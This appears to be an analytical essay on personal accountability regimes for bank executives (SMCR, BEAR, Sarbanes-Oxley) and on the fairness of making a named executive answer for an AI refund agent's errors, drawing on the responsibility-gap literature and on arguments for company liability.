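The effects of pay rules are especially hard to separate from those of personal accountability because both apply to many of the same people. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* examines pay rules at six British banks between 2014 and 2019, a period that includes the regime's first years. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) studied the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses and found no evidence that it made banks less risky, and several signs that risk had increased. Banks kept most of their executives by raising fixed pay. A rule aimed at executives' incentives can therefore fail if the firm can compensate them for it.

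Banks joined the SMCR almost four years before most smaller firms, so a researcher could check whether complaints or control failures fell at banks first, using the smaller firms as a comparison group until they joined. Insurers would be a poor comparison because a similar regime already covered their senior people before they joined. Banks differ from investment advisers in many ways, and the pandemic arrived three months after the smaller firms joined, but the results would still be more informative than another survey of senior managers.

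### Australia

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) for large banks in July 2018 and for other banks a year later. The Financial Accountability Regime later replaced it. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They found that senior executives felt more accountable under BEAR, and that this encouraged more diligent behaviour, including more slow, deliberate ("system 2") thinking.

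They spoke both to accountable executives and to people who reported to them, which makes the result more convincing than if executives had only praised themselves. But the study has no comparison group, and the regime began while a royal commission was exposing misconduct at Australian banks. Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* describes public anger that senior executives had faced no consequences. An executive who had watched colleagues being questioned on television might have become more diligent without any new law.

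APRA, the Australian regulator that oversaw the regime for banks, reviewed how three of the largest had implemented it and reported that individual accountability was clearer. Clearer accountability helps a regulator know whom to question, but it doesn't show that the banks made fewer mistakes. In Australia too, it is hard to separate the regime's effect from that of other rules. *Destructive Interference* (2024) examines about 15 years of reform to Australian banking, most of it concerned with the international capital rules known as Basel III.

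### Sarbanes-Oxley certification

American research on executives' signatures has better data, because every listed company publishes accounts and has a share price. In June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. This gave researchers an unusually clean test. If investors thought a personal oath made the accounts more reliable, share prices should have reacted when companies submitted one.

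Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no noticeable market reaction to certification. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, looked only at the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose. An executive's word may be worth more at a bank because outsiders find it particularly hard to judge what a bank owns. These two studies separate certification from the rest of the Act better than most, but they measure what investors believed about the accounts, not whether anyone took more care afterwards. The executives were also vouching for figures they had already published.

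A company that wants to report a higher profit can use optimistic accounting estimates or change the business itself, for instance by cutting research to meet a quarterly target. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that the first method became less common after the Act and the second became more common. An executive could get into trouble for certifying accounts that contained a false estimate, but accounts that show a damaging cut in research can be accurate.

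The study can't show that certification alone caused this, because the Act also changed the rules for auditors and boards, and Enron's collapse had caused widespread alarm. Still, something similar could plausibly happen with AI agents. If a bank must name an owner for every agent that can make payments, a manager might replace the agent with a tool that only recommends payments and tell staff to accept its recommendations. The register would list one fewer agent, although customers would receive the same payments.

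### Too much caution

In the PRA's survey, half the firms said the SMCR had made the industry more averse to risk. That was partly the purpose, given what banks had done before 2008. Such caution becomes a problem when executives avoid risks worth taking for customers.

Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, compared American companies with foreign ones before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Several measures of risk-taking fell at the American companies relative to the foreign ones. Greater liability for directors and officers may have caused this, but so may the Act's rules on boards and internal controls. It is also hard to judge whether the decline was good or bad without knowing which projects the companies dropped.

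The refund agent shows how the choice that is safest for an executive can be worse for customers. Suppose employees working by hand get 96% of refunds right and the agent gets 98% right. On 1,200 refunds a day, refusing to use the agent means 48 mistakes instead of 24. A regulator might investigate the executive over the agent's 24 mistakes, but it would be unlikely to ask why she had kept a system that made 48.

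An executive who is worried about her own position might also keep the agent and require a reviewer to approve everything it does. This brings back the 63 seconds per refund and recreates the arrangement her appointment was meant to fix, even though it looks careful.

The law demands only reasonable steps, so a careful executive has little to fear from an honest mistake. But this reassures her only if she believes that the regulator will agree, after a failure, that her steps were reasonable. If she had recorded the error rate of the employees the agent replaced, she could show that using the agent was the more careful choice. Fear also doesn't seem to have paralysed most firms. In the survey, 93% said that decisions were being made at the right level of seniority, and only a few reported a habit of pushing them too far up.

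### Losing good candidates

Before the regime began, legal and compliance experts said some bankers were avoiding senior posts or playing down their own importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. One source in the article thought attempts to blur accountability were not widespread. Four years later, 83% of the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had not made any senior management function hard to fill.

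A few firms, however, had trouble finding a head of operations because the job covers so much, and some made a similar point about the chief risk officer. These two executives are among the most likely to share responsibility for an AI agent. Some of those the PRA consulted also found it hard to recruit from technology companies, partly because people there know less about the regime and partly because their skills are in strong demand.

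If personal accountability deters people from taking senior jobs, which people it deters may matter more than how many. IBTimes UK's *How jailing, fining UK financial industry non-exec directors could scare off talent* reported a warning that cautious people might decline to become non-executive directors, leaving the seats to bolder ones. Accountability could also have the opposite effect, since people who intend to cut corners have more to fear from it than those who don't. The PRA found too little data to say whether the regime had put off candidates from outside British finance or reduced the variety of people in senior jobs.

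Firms might also protect themselves by hiring only people who have held such posts before. One respondent to the PRA's 2025 consultation warned of a "closed shop" if regulators distinguished too sharply between candidates with and without that experience. The PRA replied that it was adding only a brief reference to past experience and that there is no single right background for a senior manager.

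This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the regime is too weak to change behaviour. An expected loss of £1,200 or even £15,000 a year shouldn't deter someone who earns £300,000. If good candidates are staying away, they must fear the regime more than the model implies, and the same fear should make those who accept the job more careful, or at least more careful about their records. The bank can reduce the problem by choosing the agent's owner for her authority over refunds rather than her knowledge of AI. A specialist hired from a technology company could then advise her without having to become a senior manager.

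## Is it fair to hold an executive accountable for an agent nobody fully controls?

A penalty can make people more careful and still be unfair to them. The main complaint about frontline sign-off is that reviewers take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. If the head of customer operations at the imaginary bank can't prevent the refund agent's failures either, making her accountable for it may only replace a frontline scapegoat with a senior one.

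### The case against blaming her

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and she must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out. Few people would blame a driver whose brakes fail without warning the day after a proper service, because she meets neither condition. Applied to the bank, the argument runs as follows:

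1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control and knowledge to prevent it.
2. Nobody at the bank has that much control over the refund agent, or knows enough about how it will fail.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone at the bank, including the head of customer operations.

Step 2 is the controversial one, but there are good reasons to accept it. The agent handles 1,200 refunds a day, or about 300,000 a year. If the head of customer operations spent even ten seconds on each, it would take her more than three hours a day, and she would understand each refund less well than the reviewers do. So she has almost no control over any particular refund.

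The executive doesn't control the model either. The bank rents the agent, and the supplier may replace the underlying model overnight without telling anyone, leaving her accountable for an agent she has never tested.

Testing also leaves a lot unknown. If she runs the agent on 3,000 old refunds and it never pays a hundred times too much, the true rate of that error could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That would mean 300 such payments a year. The estimate also assumes that future refunds resemble the old ones and that the model stays the same. Mills warns that an agent making thousands of small decisions can harm people before they notice, so customers may not alert her in time.

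Matthias made the best-known version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He wrote that the operator of a machine is normally responsible for what it does, as long as it works as the manufacturer specified. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, which gives her control.

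Machines that learn don't fit this rule. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The lift had changed its own program since it left the factory, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do. Such a lift has to make mistakes to learn, so the mistake isn't a defect. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. He thought it unjust to blame people for machines they could not sufficiently control, but also thought society could not do without the machines.

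The refund agent only partly fits Matthias's description. His lift changed itself, whereas the agent's model changes because someone at the supplier decides to replace it. That person could warn the bank, and the bank could require a warning in its contract. Matthias also conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. The same reasoning could apply to an executive who knows the dangers and uses the machine anyway.

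### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. They also point out that a gap can arise without a learning machine. Large organisations have long caused harm for which no individual clearly deserves blame, because many people each contributed a little.

| Gap | What is missing | Does a named owner close it? |
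|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Only if she was at fault |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for what happened | Partly, if she understands the agent well enough |
| Public accountability | A public official who can explain a decision to a public body, such as a parliament | Partly, if the owner is a public official and the supplier gives her the information |
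| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and who are able and motivated to do it | Largely, if she has the power to act |

The scapegoat objection is about culpability, and it is right that putting someone's name on a register can't make them guilty. But naming an owner can do more to close the other gaps. If the head of customer operations learns before the launch that preventing wrong refunds is her job, she has a reason to look for problems that everyone else might leave to a colleague.

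She should also be able to explain why the bank trusted the model with refunds and what checks she arranged, even if she doesn't know why it read £40 as £25. In *The three-year test*, Shabad (2026) proposes that a senior leader should be able to defend a significant decision three years later, under hostile questioning and without documents. He argues that a complete record of what a system did is no substitute for a person who understood it, and that accountability becomes "ceremonial" when the accountable person didn't really make the decision.

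Shabad is right that a log can't show why the bank accepted a risk, but banning documents seems too strict. One of his own examples is Danske Bank, whose leaders could not answer many of the Danish regulator's questions after a money-laundering scandal. According to Shabad, the regulator attributed this to poorly documented decisions. An executive who needs her notes to explain a decision from 2026 may have understood it well at the time.

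The public accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe doesn't arise at a private bank, but it would at a government agency that used an agent to pay benefits. They mention American states whose private contractors could not or would not say why their welfare software had failed. A named official in that position could tell a committee very little. Her agency would need a contract that required the supplier to explain such failures.

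### She decided to use the agent

The most direct reply to the objection is that the head of customer operations answers for her own decisions, not for every refund. She decides whether the bank uses the agent, how much it may pay without approval and how many people check its work. She can have both control and knowledge when she makes these decisions.

An executive chooses a policy, and an error rate is the kind of knowledge she needs for that. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, she can predict about 24 wrong refunds tomorrow, but not which ones. An investigator can fairly ask why she accepted that number and how she planned to find the mistakes. Similarly, a bus company manager who makes drivers work 16-hour shifts can't predict which of them will crash, but he can predict that tired drivers crash more often. Matthias argued that such rates don't help to decide who is responsible,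 because even if 97% of lifts run at close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. He has a point about a single long wait on the 34th floor, but an executive can judge a policy without predicting each error.

Not knowing how an agent will behave can even be a reason to blame the executive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads if she knows nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. If the supplier refuses to tell the bank about new models, the head of customer operations knows she can't predict what the agent will do next month. She could lower its payment limits or refuse to use it. IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence* reports that a Governance Institute of Australia white paper takes a similar view, advising boards to treat deploying an agent as a decision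 to delegate rather than a technology purchase.

Holding the head of customer operations accountable is fair only if she makes the decisions about the agent. Suppose the board bought the agent to save £2 million a year, the finance director won't pay for a fourth reviewer, and only the chief operations officer can switch the agent off. She then has little more control than her reviewers, so making her the owner would be unfair and would protect the people who made the important choices.

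Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer a way to tell a real owner from a nominal one. They say organisations should design AI systems so that at least one person understands what the system can and can't do, knows she may have to answer for it, and is capable of meeting that responsibility. This condition, which they call "tracing", is meant to prevent both scapegoating and avoidable accidents for which nobody is blamed. For the refund agent, a simple test would be whether the head of customer operations could stop it this afternoon without anyone's permission. If she couldn't, the bank should give her that power or name an owner who has it.

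Most executives have some control over an agent, but not full control. Suppose the executive who owns a bank's refund agent asks for two more reviewers in March, the finance director refuses in April, and the agent fails badly in June. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on what she did after the refusal. She could have sent fewer refunds to the reviewers, reduced the agent's limits or taken the dispute to the board. If she did all of this and the board overruled her, the directors should answer for that decision. If she sent one email and carried on as before, she deserves some of the blame, though so does the finance director. The bank could make responsibility easier to establish by recording every refusal of an owner's request for safeguards, and who refused it.

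### She accepted the role

Another defence of holding an executive accountable is that she agreed to it. In Matthias's account, an operator accepts responsibility for a machine by putting it into use. The head of customer operations accepts it more explicitly by signing her Statement of Responsibilities, and the bank pays her well, partly for carrying this kind of risk.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby defend a version of this idea for medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect. They think the people involved should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for outcomes even when they are not strictly to blame. At the bank, the head of customer operations might promise in advance to explain any serious failure, apologise to the customers and put it right, whoever caused it.

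An executive could reasonably accept a financial risk for an agent she doesn't fully control. Many executives' bonuses already depend on results they don't fully control, such as sales. But signing a contract can't make anyone guilty. A regulator that banned her from finance would be declaring her unfit for her job. If she had been as careful as anyone could be, that declaration would be false even though she had signed.

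Consent and a salary aren't enough to justify blaming the executive, because they would also justify blaming the reviewers, who took their jobs voluntarily and knew they would have to approve refunds. The executive differs from the reviewers because she has power over the conditions in which everyone works. If she doesn't have that power, her consent counts for much less, and paying her another £50,000 a year to take the blame for something she can't influence wouldn't make it fair.

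An executive's consent to be held accountable for an agent can go out of date. She may have accepted responsibility for an agent that pays refunds of up to £50, and a year later her bank may let it settle £5,000 insurance claims. The bank should ask for her agreement again whenever it gives the agent new powers, and she needs to be able to say no without losing her job.

### She only has to take reasonable steps

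There is a simpler answer to the objection under the UK regime, which doesn't penalise executives for everything that goes wrong in their areas. If the head of customer operations couldn't reasonably have done anything, she has committed no misconduct. The objection would be far stronger against a rule that fined the accountable executive after every serious failure.

This fairness leaves some harm for which nobody deserves blame. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society can tolerate this. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took all reasonable precautions, and people accept this without insisting that someone be blamed.

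Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but they doubt that much follows from comparing AI with bridges, because engineers have a good idea of what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is still disputed. They also don't want to leave the standard to technical experts, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's opinion of what is acceptable.

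An unsettled standard can be unfair to both executives and customers. The head of customer operations may find out only after a failure how much testing a regulator expected of her. But if no bank tests its agents properly, she can argue that she did what other banks do, and customers will keep getting the wrong refunds.

An executive may also meet the standard on paper without making any real judgement. Montagnani and Passador (2026) warn in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act Age* that the procedures in the EU's AI Act could turn directors' oversight into a formality. Their concern is company directors, but an executive who has to prove she took reasonable steps faces much the same temptation.

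The reasonable-steps test also becomes hard to apply fairly when one person owns too many agents. Suppose the bank makes the head of customer operations the owner of 60 agents and she can spare four hours a week for them, or four minutes each. She is in nearly the same position as a reviewer with 63 seconds per refund, and she will probably approve most of what her staff put in front of her. She may delegate, but then it is her deputies who know the agents.

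Courts may not accept overload as an excuse for an executive. In a 2026 case about directors' duties, Australia's Federal Court said that directors can't use the volume of information they receive as an excuse, as Petrin reports in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026). That seems fair for a board, which can ask for shorter papers, but it is less fair for an executive if somebody else decides how many agents she owns. The bank could limit the number of agents per owner, or let her refuse a new agent until she has time to oversee it.

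### Holding only the company responsible

Petrin, a law professor at York University in Canada, expects AI to push the law towards holding companies responsible in their own right, with managers' personal fault playing a marginal role.

Petrin thinks companies should owe a duty to use AI safely that doesn't depend on any individual's mistake, because of a weakness in the present law. In Britain and Canada, people who sue a company for harm outside a contract usually have to show that a person did something wrong and then attribute that wrong to the company. If an AI system caused the harm and no employee was at fault, the claim may fail. Some American courts have got around this by adding together what several employees did or knew.

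Courts already tend to look to the organisation when AI causes harm. For example, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible when the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information. Petrin finds that existing law can still deal with most cases, because someone can usually trace the harm to a company's failure in designing, testing or supervising the system. He sees narrow exceptions where everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or where an offence requires intent or knowledge that no person had.

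A good argument for holding the company responsible is that it may control what no single executive can. At the bank, the finance director sets the budget, the chief operations officer manages the supplier and the head of customer operations runs the refunds department. The failure may come from the way their decisions combine, which none of them controls alone. The bank does control this, at least in the sense that it could have organised the work differently. It also has the money to compensate customers, which an executive usually doesn't.

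But a company can act only through people. If the supplier announces on Friday that it will replace the model on Monday, somebody has to decide whether to pause the agent. If that is nobody's job, the gap in active responsibility is back. A fine on the bank would also cost her very little personally.

Company liability alone would not protect the reviewers either. The bank could compensate every customer and still dismiss the reviewer who approved the refunds. If it had named no executive as accountable, the reviewer's name might be the only one on the record. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that when nobody clearly deserves blame, people may want a scapegoat even more.

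Petrin still gives managers a role, as stewards who make sure that the right systems, processes and controls are in place, and he suggests judging them on that rather than on their individual decisions. This is close to what the SMCR already expects of a senior manager. The main difference is that he doubts managers' personal liability will remain relevant. He presents that change as a long-term development, because he thinks AI has not yet transformed their duties.

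### Combining the two

A company can be strictly liable, meaning it must pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault, while its executives face penalties only if they were careless. This avoids the most serious unfairness to both sides, since customers are compensated even when no one was careless, and careful executives aren't penalized.

If the faulty update that underpaid 4,000 customers cost each of them £15, the bank owes them £60,000, and none of them needs to prove anything about the head of customer operations. A regulator can consider her conduct separately. If she had arranged a daily check that caught the fault after 200 refunds, the bank would still owe £3,000, but she would face no penalty. She might face one if she had cancelled the check to save money.

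Petrin is sceptical about strict liability for all uses of AI. Some uses are much more dangerous than others, and he notes that research on strict liability for companies has cast doubt on whether it achieves its aims. But he thinks it may suit particular applications. Refunds are a good candidate because the loss is easy to calculate and the bank owes the money anyway. The loss from an agent's wrongful refusal of a mortgage would be much harder to calculate, since nobody knows what the customer would have done with the house.

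Strict liability should also apply equally to employees' mistakes. If employees would make 48 mistakes a day and the agent makes 24, a bank that had to pay only for the agent's mistakes might go back to using employees despite their extra mistakes.

Making companies pay doesn't remove the need for someone to be careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a liability scheme misses risky behaviour that causes no provable harm, and that a rich company may pay and carry on. A regulator could deal with the first problem by acting, before anyone gets hurt, against an executive whose controls are plainly inadequate. The SMCR's Conduct Rules already allow this in principle.

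Some failures will be beyond the control of both the executive and the bank. Mills warns that if many financial firms rely on one model provider and it has an outage or a security breach, individual firms may be unable to fully protect themselves. The bank could still reasonably compensate its customers and try to recover the money from the provider. The head of customer operations should answer for whether the bank had a fallback, but not for the outage. Neither the bank's payment nor a penalty against her would hold the provider's managers accountable, though they may have had more control over the failure than anyone at the bank.
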